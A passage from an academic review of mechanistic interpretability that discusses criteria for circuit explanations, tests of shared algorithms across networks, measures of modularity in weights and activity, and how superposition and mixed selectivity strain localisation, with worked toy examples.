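| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))$ and $h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x))$ and $h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $t(x)$ and $t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $t(x)$ and $t_{>i}(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

Each equality may fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. In the adding network, equivalence means that the activations at $L$ translate to 3 when the input is (1, 2, 3). Replaceability means that if a researcher computes $1 + 2$ by hand, translates the result into an activation and inserts it at $L$, the network still outputs 6. The prefix conditions are there because small errors can accumulate. An algorithm with 20 steps, each wrong independently on 5% of inputs, would get every step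 right on only about 36% of inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of two-part clauses. The model was 99.76% accurate on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. In their account, the first layer gathers each clause into one position, 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

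Two descriptions of the 34 neurons were compared. In the simpler description, a neuron is active when the formula is true under at least one assignment in a given set. The more complex description uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Error rate at the neuron step | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (wrong internal state) | 30.9% | 18.2% |
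| Replaceability (changed answer) | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple description reproduces the model's answers better but is worse at predicting what the neurons do, so anyone testing only outputs would have chosen it.

Replaceability tests also measure how much an explanation leaves out. Substituting the proposed first step changed 4.2% of the answers, partly because the account ignores any influence of earlier clauses on a clause's representation. The neuron results depend on how Palumbo and colleagues translated symbols back into activations. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the error rates rose to 13.5% for the simple description and 24.9% for the trees. If neurons seldom reach such values together on real formulas, the low error rates partly result from overstimulation.

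Whether the equivalence conditions hold also depends on the translation. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The second step of the explanation had almost no error when they treated intermediate values with the same later effects as equal, but its error rate was 100% when they compared the values rounded to one decimal place. A coarse translation ignores harmless variation but can hide a real mismatch.

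### Whether two networks use the same algorithm

Researchers can sometimes ask whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two algorithmic explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition only makes sense if the allowed maps between networks and algorithms are limited. Sutter and colleagues showed that if every map were allowed, nearly every network would implement every algorithm. All explanations would then be equivalent.

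Their test makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then asks whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error. In each of $n$ rounds, both networks score a point if they are closer to their own variant. With $s$ points in total,

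$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left| \frac{s}{n} - 1 \right|$$

If each network is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. If each is closer to its own variant only half the time, $s/n$ is 1 and congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They used four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count duplicates, with 100 implementations of each. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

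On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models. But with only two families, it is hard to tell whether the low score between them reflects different algorithms or some other difference. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with itself on two tasks, predicting the next word and identifying parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, well above the 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task, so the score may partly reflect which model the activations come from.

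The test also can't independently support a circuit's boundary, because it uses that boundary to make the variants. If the circuit omits part of the mechanism, altering the supposedly irrelevant components may change the algorithm.

### The unit of explanation as a hypothesis

All these tests begin with a choice of units, such as heads, layers or directions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose treating that choice as a hypothesis. They warn that researchers often assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method gave good results. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, experimenters can still decode task variables from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that is individually selective for those variables. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would miss the information carried by the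 rest.

In their view, evidence from neighbouring levels should constrain the choice. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the population does the same computation without it, and if the finding is a pattern across a population, whether a few neurons are enough. This would have helped with the layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small, where the result for one direction conflicts with the result for the whole layer. Under this principle, researchers should look for such conflicts, but it gives them no way to decide which level to believe. Makelov and colleagues needed further experiments, including the one with random weights, to make their case.

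Hu and colleagues' other principles separate claims that are easily confused. Finding information in an activation does not show that the network uses it. Showing that a component affects the behaviour does not establish what the component does, partly because an intervention disturbs other components. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Researchers who know what each component does still need to find out how the components depend on one another. They should then ask which parts of the account stay the same across tasks, training runs and models. If the algorithm stays the same while the attention heads that carry it out change, heads may have been the wrong unit of analysis. All of these conclusions also depend on how the researcher measures the network.

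A study of mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) shows how interventions can reveal a circuit's organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, activity in a motor planning area in both hemispheres of the brain predicts that movement. Each hemisphere might sustain the plan alone, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. After the experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but after they silenced it in both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait.

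Hu and colleagues conclude that the hemispheres are connected, partly redundant modules. Either can maintain the plan, and the intact one can restore the other. A boundary around one hemisphere might therefore pass a sufficiency test, as either of two redundant heads does. But the recovery needs both hemispheres and the link between them. The experimenters could see this only because they recorded the activity after the disturbance as well as the movement that followed.

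## Measurements of modules in weights and activity

Unlike a circuit, which is defined for one task, a module is meant to be a unit of the network whatever the task. If GPT-2 small had a module for copying names, it would consist of the same neurons or heads whether the model was completing an IOI sentence, continuing a list of names or doing something else.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural modularity, which depends on how the connections are grouped, from functional modularity, which depends on whether the groups do distinct jobs. Neither guarantees the other, since groups with few connections between them may still do the same job, and a single job may be spread over several groups.

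### Connections that cross a boundary

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural modularity from the weights alone. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of an edge. Let $\text{vol}(X)$ be the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in group $X$, added up over the group, and let $W(X, \bar{X})$ be the total strength of the edges that leave the group. For a division into $k$ groups, the normalised cut is

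$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term of the n-cut is the share of a group's connection strength that goes outside the group, so the n-cut is 0 if no connection crosses a boundary and $k$ if all of them do.

An example network has neurons a and b in one layer and c and d in the next. The weights from a to c and from b to d have size 4, and those from a to d and from b to c have size 1. Every neuron has a total strength of 5, so every pair has a volume of 10.

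| Division | Strength that crosses | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 2 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 8 | 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 10 | 10/10 + 10/10 = 2 |

The first division is the best one, but its low score may not come from training, because any set of unequal weights lets some divisions score better than others. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. In the example, the four weights can be arranged in six ways. Two arrangements have a best n-cut of 0.4 and the other four about 1.1, so a network this small could easily score 0.4 by luck.

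They divided real networks into 12 groups. Small fully connected image classifiers had an n-cut of 10.2 to 10.4 before training, which means that about 86% of an average group's connection strength went outside the group. Training usually lowered the n-cut. Networks trained with dropout were typically more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and often more clusterable than all 50. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Results were mixed for smaller convolutional networks, another design for processing images. Mid-sized ones trained on CIFAR-10 were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning, which deletes weak connections.

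An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 320 shuffles. Of ten pruned CIFAR-10 networks, one was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies and five were less clusterable than all of them. The paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". A network can be more clusterable than every shuffled copy even when most of its connection strength is between groups, so the comparison is better evidence that training groups the weights than that the groups have clear boundaries.

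A very low n-cut isn't always informative either. Some networks scored almost 0 because the algorithm had split off a few neurons that were practically disconnected from everything else. Filan and colleagues judged that these scores didn't reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained the networks until the scores rose.

They also tested whether separate computations produce clusters by training networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit, which the network had to name. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately. The networks trained on unrelated digits were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies, although their n-cuts were no lower.

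### Whether the clusters have distinct jobs

In a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues asked whether such clusters have particular functions. They divided the neurons of image classifiers into 16 or 32 clusters, split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They called a piece important if removing it lowered accuracy, and coherent if its neurons responded to related things.

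Unusually many clusters were more important than nearly all of the random groups they were compared with, but the average cluster was often unremarkable. On a measure where 1 means "as important as a random group", the average was only 0.68 in the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by weights and 1.21 in VGG-16, a larger network trained on ImageNet. Clustering can thus find some very important groups along with many that matter much less.

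To test for coherence, Hod and colleagues generated images that each activated a whole cluster as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, the clusters responded to such images more strongly than random groups of neurons did, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related visual features. But removing a cluster rarely harmed some classes of image much more than others, and the damage was often spread more evenly across classes than when a random group was removed. So if the clusters have functions, they don't correspond to the categories that the network was trained to recognise. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for screening because it can find clusters worth studying, though it can't identify what they do.

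### Masks that pick out weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering neurons because two operations can use different weights but pass through the same neurons, which then do little more than carry signals. They therefore define a module as the weights a network needs for a given function. To find these weights, they freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The training rewards good performance on the chosen function and penalises every weight kept. Inverting the mask deletes only the module.

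Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses different weights for different operations, and whether it reuses the same weights when it performs the same operation twice. Networks that learned both to add and to multiply separated the operations to some degree, sharing fewer weights between them in the middle layers than near the input and output. To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute $a + b$ and $c + d$, both modulo 100, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The table gives the accuracy after masking, compared with 1% for guessing.

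| Weights kept | Feedforward network: $a + b$ | Feedforward network: $c + d$ | Recurrent network: $a + b$ | Recurrent network: $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights. Weight sharing between two computations depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether the computations were the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to route different inputs to the same place without changing how it represents them.

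Csordás and colleagues found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained a mask on a subset of the commands that contained all the rules, and the weights it kept did badly on new combinations. The full network had handled those combinations with weights specific to them. They conclude that the networks had probably learned patterns instead of general rules.

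*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion with a similar method. In one task, a network sees four images and picks the one that breaks the rule that one shape must be inside another and touching it. A network could learn this rule as a single template, or it could detect "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results. Lepori and colleagues trained a mask to pick out the weights for each possible detector, then tested the network with only those weights and with those weights removed. If the detectors are separate, removing the "inside" weights should mainly reduce accuracy on trials that depend on "inside".

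Many, but not all, of the image and language networks behaved this way. On a rule about number and contact, one image network seemed to use a small, separable set of weights to detect contact but to detect number more diffusely. Because training a mask is a search, it might produce a useful subnetwork that the network's original training did not. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, and three of their results, including one for the number and contact rule, did not differ significantly from those controls.

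The two studies disagree about whether networks build solutions out of parts, mostly because they test different things. Lepori and colleagues point out that the masks in the command experiment covered whole subsets of commands, so nobody looked for a subnetwork that carries out "twice" wherever it occurs. But their own networks used each detector for only one rule, so they did not test whether a network would reuse its "inside" detector in another context. A network can give every operation its own weights and still learn the same operation twice, as the adding networks did. Those networks have one addition module if modules are counted by function, and two if they are counted by weights.

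### Two groups with few connections between them

Researchers who find a dense cluster of neurons, in a brain or an artificial network, often expect it to have its own function. Béna and Goodman tested this inference by building networks with two modules of 25 neurons, each fully connected inside. Each module received one of two handwritten digits. The network had to report one of the digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or mixed. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

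They measured structural modularity by $Q$, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected if the connections were random. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, then in these networks

$$Q = \frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}$$

By this formula, $Q$ has a maximum of 0.5, and it reaches 0.4 with about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction and 0.49 with about 6. Values above 0.4 normally count as very modular, but the modules were still only weakly specialised at that level. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by how well another network could read each digit from a module, by the effects of ablation, and by correlations in activity. All three measures followed the same trend.

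Small modules, few connections and unrelated digits all encouraged specialisation. When both modules received both digits, they specialised once neither had enough neurons to recognise both. Well-connected modules lost their specialisation during a single run, as soon as they exchanged information, so whether they appear specialised depends on when in the run they are measured.

These are toy networks, and structure and function do sometimes match. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* describes recurrent networks trained to recognise human activities with a penalty on their wiring. They developed four structural modules, and removing one impaired recognition of some activities much more than others. Functional specialisation can also appear before structural specialisation, the reverse of what one might expect. This happened in *Emergence of functionally differentiated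 structures via mutual information minimization*, where training made two groups of neurons carry different information.

Imposing structure directly has been less successful. According to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers its accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles. Filan and colleagues had made small networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but their result concerned only the weights.

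### Groups of neurons in language models

In a transformer, the residual stream connects every component to all later ones, so research on modules in language models has relied mainly on activity. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following neuroscientists' divisions between networks in the human brain. For each task, they used gradients to estimate every MLP neuron's effect on the answer and kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

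Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When they disrupted the neurons for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was strongest for language (20.4% against less than 0.5%) and weaker for social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%). It held when they kept as few as 0.05% of the neurons or as many as 5%.

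This is good evidence of functional specialisation, but less clear evidence of four bounded modules. An overlap of 12.9% between sets of equal size means two tasks in one domain share only about 23% of their neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, far more than the 0.1% expected by chance. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains, but Han and colleagues had set the number of groups to four. The neurons for the different reasoning domains also lie in the same middle and late layers, and their effects on the answer don't show how densely they are connected to one another.

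Whether a model looks modular can also depend on which units researchers examine. Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons. In Li and Subramani's ablations, neurons were far more task-specific than whole components.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without starting from a list of tasks. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then divided the resulting graph into communities.

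One community helps the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed their tests, 99.7% ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then studied six of its neurons, one in each of six layers. They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is 0 when an intervention leaves the model's predictions unchanged. On prompts ending in "an", deleting the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Deleting almost all of the other 86,000 or so MLP neurons in those layers gave only 0.053. (They kept four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts.)

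The six neurons are necessary as a group and, within those layers, sufficient. No single one is indispensable, since removing any one of them when the other neurons in those layers were already removed barely changed the result. The test leaves the attention heads and all the other layers intact, so it can't show that the mechanism is limited to these neurons.

This method left most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The communities' boundaries also depended on a resolution setting that makes them larger or smaller. The 10.3% figure pools six settings, none of which covered more than 5.7% of prompts alone. At each setting, the algorithm puts every neuron in only one community, although a neuron may well take part in several mechanisms.

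Researchers can also choose the number of modules. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), a module for "Algorithmic Programming" appears when the researchers ask for ten modules and splits into narrower ones when they ask for twenty. If the narrow modules fit inside the broad one, both levels may be real, as organs and cells are, but then neither ten nor twenty is the single correct count.

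### Experts

Some language models have modules by design. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many separate ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The architecture defines exactly which weights belong to each expert, so the open question is whether an expert has a distinct function.

Many experts in mixture-of-experts models seem to specialise, but far from all. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports experts that perform narrow operations, such as rejoining word fragments in early layers or enforcing formatting rules in late ones. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) examined the ten words most closely associated with the output of each of 8,192 experts. For about 15% of the experts, all ten words belonged to one clear category. Another 8% turned one kind of thing into another, such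 as verb stems into endings, and 12% were catch-alls for common tokens and fragments left over from tokenisation. About two thirds fitted none of these groups. Numbers were spread over five clusters of experts, so one expert need not match one human category even when its own role is clear.

How many experts count as specialised also depends on a cut-off. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how heavily the router uses each expert for Hebrew and for English. If a preference score beyond 0.1 in either direction counts as specialised, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model were specialised, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The score measures only when the router uses an expert, so two experts that serve different languages could be doing the same work, like the two sets of weights that had each learned to add.

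### The scale of a connection

Another problem with measures based on weights is that the strength of a connection is partly arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output 0 when their total input is negative and pass a positive input on unchanged. Dividing such a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant added to its input) by 10, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10, doesn't change what the network computes. In the four-neuron example, doing this to neuron a changes its outgoing weights from 4 and 1 to 40 and 10, which raises the best n-cut from 0.4 to 0.7. Training may seldom produce such lopsided weights, but anyone using a criterion based on the strength of interactions still has to choose which of these equivalent networks to measure.

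Measures based on activity can avoid the arbitrary scale of weights. Shilov and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation. If the network is rescaled so that the activation is ten times smaller, the sensitivity is ten times larger and the score stays the same. But activations exist only for particular inputs, and Shilov and colleagues found that their communities were sensitive to the text they had used. Researchers who use activity therefore have to choose a set of inputs, much as they do when they look for a circuit.

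## Distributed representations and the criteria they strain

Researchers looking for circuits and modules usually start with a list of units, such as heads, neurons or weights, and try to find the ones that do a particular job. But a network may not divide its work among its units in this way. Philosophers were debating the implications for mechanisms about thirty years before anyone mapped the IOI circuit.

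### The connectionist debate

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, describe two assumptions that scientists often make when they look for a mechanism. The first, decomposition, is that a system's activity results from a few simpler operations that interact only a little. The second, localisation, is that particular components perform those operations. Either assumption may be false. Both work best in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, where each part's behaviour depends mainly on its own workings. They work less well in what Bechtel and Richardson call integrated systems, where the organisation of the whole helps to determine what each part does. Mitochondria, for example, descend from independent organisms, but biologists can't explain how they work now without considering the rest of the cell.

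Connectionist networks, which model thinking with many simple interconnected units, strain the criteria further because what a single unit does may not correspond to any recognisable part of the task. The explanation then has to appeal to how the units interact instead of giving each one a function. Bechtel and Richardson still count this as mechanistic, as the title of the last section in their chapter on interconnected networks indicates: "Mechanistic Explanations without Functional Decomposition and Localization".

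Researchers often say that such networks use distributed representations, but they have meant different things by this. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished three meanings in 1991. An extended representation uses many units for each item. A coarse code is an extended representation in which each unit responds to a wide range of inputs and these ranges overlap, so precision comes from pooling the units' responses. Van Gelder thought that neither definition was strong enough. He required superposition, in which the same units or weights represent several items. In the thesis *Distributed Representation*, he describes this as a single state of the system representing many contents at once. Superposition comes in degrees, because two items may share only some of their units.

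Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly. Suppose one feature raises the activity of two neurons, $p$ and $q$, equally, while another raises $p$ and lowers $q$ by the same amount. Both neurons help to represent both features, so van Gelder would call the features superposed. But $p + q$ depends only on the first feature and $p - q$ only on the second, so a change of axes separates them. In the narrower sense, a network has superposition only if it stores more features than it has dimensions, and then no choice of axes can give every feature its own axis.

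### Components that are themselves distributed

If decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, distributed networks look like counterexamples. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that mechanists must either accept such counterexamples or broaden their concept of mechanistic explanation to include them. According to Hochstein, Silberstein also worries that broadening the concept would make it trivial, because little would then distinguish a mechanistic explanation from any other causal one.

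Mechanists can answer that a component doesn't have to be a single unit or lie in one place. Bechtel and Richardson had already said that a functional unit may be spread through a system. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel applies this idea to a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word of a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb, such as "feed", although the singular "Mary" is closer to the verb.

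Elman analysed the network's 70 hidden units together rather than looking for one responsible for agreement. He used principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, and identified directions that distinguished "boy hears boys" from "boys hear boy". Bechtel regards this as decomposition and localisation because it identifies a subtask, making the verb agree with its subject, and finds where the network carries the information for it. The component identified this way is a direction across many units.

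This answers the charge of triviality, since the claim that a particular direction carries grammatical number could be false. But Elman's analysis shows only that the information is present. Bechtel writes that the differences "presumably" account for the network's performance. Showing that they do would require intervening along those directions.

### Three features in two neurons

The answer is harder to apply when a network has more features than dimensions. The smallest symmetrical example has two neurons, $a$ and $b$, and three features, each represented by a direction of length 1:

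$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The directions are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine of the angle between any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the strengths of the features in the input, the neurons' activations are

$$a = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3, \qquad b = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}(x_2 - x_3)$$

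A later layer can read a feature by multiplying these activations by the matching components of the feature's direction and adding the results. For feature 1, this gives $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3)$, and the other two readings have the same form. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Setting negative readings to 0, as many artificial neurons do, then recovers the input exactly.

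When two features are present, the reading for each is only ½. When all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. Storing features this way therefore works well only if they are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together.

The table shows what happens to each feature's reading when it is the only one present and an experimenter sets one neuron to zero.

| Feature present | Both neurons intact | Neuron $a$ ablated | Neuron $b$ ablated |
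|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Ablating $a$ erases feature 1 and weakens the other two. Ablating $b$ leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because either one now produces a reading of 0.25 for both. Mean ablation gives the same numbers if the three features are equally common and equally strong, because each neuron's average activation is then 0.

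Ablating a direction instead of a neuron doesn't fully solve the problem. Removing all activity along a direction $u$ of length 1 lowers feature $i$'s reading by $(f_i \cdot u)^2$, and in this example the three reductions always add up to 1.5. Erasing one feature lowers its reading by 1, so it must also lower the other two readings by a total of 0.5. To remove only feature 1, the experimenter has to subtract $x_1 f_1$, which requires working out how strongly feature 1 is present on that input.

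In larger spaces the side effects are much smaller. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in magnitude, so erasing one would lower the reading of the other by only about 0.13%.

### More operations than neurons

A layer can also compute with more features than it has neurons. Suppose that there are six features, A to F, each either on or off, and that the network has to detect every pair that is on together. There are 15 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take 15 neurons. Ten are enough if each one receives three features:

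ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Each neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive, so it fires when at least two of its three features are on. Every pair of features occurs in exactly two of the ten neurons. An output for "A and B" can require both ABC and ABD to fire. If A and C are on instead, ABC fires but ABD doesn't, so the output stays off.

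The layer detects all 15 pairs without error when at most two features are on. With A, B and E on, ABC and ACE both fire, so the output for "A and C" turns on even though C is off.

The connection from A to ABC contributes to both "A and B" and "A and C", and deleting it breaks both. Csordás and colleagues defined modules as sets of weights because different operations can pass through the same neurons, but this layer shows that operations can share weights too.

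Kaarel Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that far fewer neurons can be enough. A single layer can detect every pair among $m$ sparse features, with a small error, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$. With eight times as many features, there are about 64 times as many pairs, but the layer needs only about four times as many neurons, ignoring slowly growing factors. This holds even if the inputs are in superposition. They also proved that a deep network with layers of $d$ neurons can imitate a sparse logical circuit roughly $d^{1.5}$ units wide.

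Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, also in 2024, found a limit on how far this can go. Their argument is about information. Listing $k$ arbitrary operations, such as which $k$ pairs to detect, takes on the order of $k \log k$ bits, and the network has to hold this list in its weights. A layer with $n$ neurons has on the order of $n^2$ weights, each of limited precision, so

$$n \geq c\sqrt{k \log k}$$

for some constant $c$. Detecting every possible pair escapes this limit because there is no choice of pairs to record. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, so the number of operations can grow almost with the square of the number of neurons. Merely storing $k$ features can take far fewer neurons, on the order of $\log k$.

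When a network performs more operations than it has neurons, and each operation needs at least one neuron, some neurons must serve several operations, and their incoming weights usually do too. But these proofs concern what a network could do with suitable weights, and they don't show that training produces such weights.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

If each neuron had one job, the neurons that respond most selectively to one category should be among those that the network needs most. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in 2018. They measured each unit's selectivity as

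$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 4 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. When they ablated units, the loss of accuracy was no greater for highly selective units than for unselective ones.

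Overall accuracy may understate a selective unit's importance. In a classifier with 365 equally common classes, a unit that matters for only one class can't lower accuracy by more than 0.27 percentage points. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues measured accuracy on single classes in a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 units in one layer that mattered most for ski resorts reduced accuracy on that class from 81% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%, but hardly changed overall accuracy. Because they chose those units by their effect on the class, the result shows that a unit's importance can be specific but doesn't show that its selectivity predicts its importance.

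Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty, along with Morcos's, as evidence that a unit's selectivity predicts its importance poorly. Networks may not need selective units at all. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training and, in one network, reduced it by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy.

Neuroscientists have found something similar in the prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to combinations of task variables, a property called mixed selectivity. Hu and colleagues' example of decoding a task without the selective neurons comes from a 2013 study by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, in which monkeys had to remember two objects in order. The neural activity also varied along many independent dimensions, but along fewer on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

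A mixed neuron can make later computation easier. No weighted sum of two on-or-off variables $x$ and $y$ gives their exclusive or. But if a neuron $z$ fires exactly when both are on, then $x + y - 2z$ equals the exclusive or.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, treats mixed selectivity as the neuroscientists' name for what interpretability researchers call polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated things. But the two can have different causes. Polysemanticity can come from superposition, which fits many features into too few dimensions and so causes interference between them. Mixed selectivity can come from adding a dimension to represent a combination of two variables, which need not cause interference.

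Later recordings suggest that the amount of mixing varies between brain areas. David Raposo and colleagues reported in 2014 that neurons in rats' parietal cortex mixed task variables without forming distinct groups. In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues found groups of neurons in rats' frontal cortex that each tracked a particular decision variable.

### What happens to each criterion

Spatial boundaries cannot separate features that use the same neurons. In the two-neuron example, features 2 and 3 both use $a$ and $b$, so any line around the neurons of one also encloses the neurons of the other.

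Strength of interaction is still useful, but researchers have to measure it between features. Dense wiring doesn't rule out a division of labour. In the macaque visual system, about a third of the possible connections between 32 regions exist, and the regions still seem to do different things (Bechtel, 1997, *Dynamics and Decomposition*). For features in superposition, the cosine between their directions is a natural measure of interaction. In the two-neuron example, the cosine is half as large as a feature's effect on its own reading, which is too large for near-decomposability.

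In a larger network, the same features may be nearly decomposable on a simple input and much less so on a complicated one, because interference adds up across active features. If 50 random directions are active at equal strength in 768 dimensions, each typically contributes only about 0.036 of interference to another feature's reading, but their combined interference is typically about 0.26.

Ablation needs different units, because ablating single neurons can mislead researchers in two ways. If 100 neurons contribute equally to a feature, removing one lowers the reading by 1%, so a cut-off could exclude them all, as it could with Gao and Gao's heads. If a neuron serves several operations, an experimenter may credit it only with the one they tested. Bechtel and Richardson borrow the psychologist Richard Gregory's example of a radio that hums after someone removes a resistor. It would be wrong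 to conclude that the resistor is a hum suppressor. Someone who ablates neuron ABC and tests only "A and B" could make the same mistake, because the ablation also breaks "A and C" and "B and C".

Stimulation needs different units for similar reasons. Raising $b$ from rest produces a positive reading for feature 2, while lowering it produces one for feature 3. Lowering $a$ produces weak readings for both. Adding activity along $f_2$ works better, but it also lowers the readings of features 1 and 3 by half the amount added. The test is therefore cleanest on inputs where the other features are absent.

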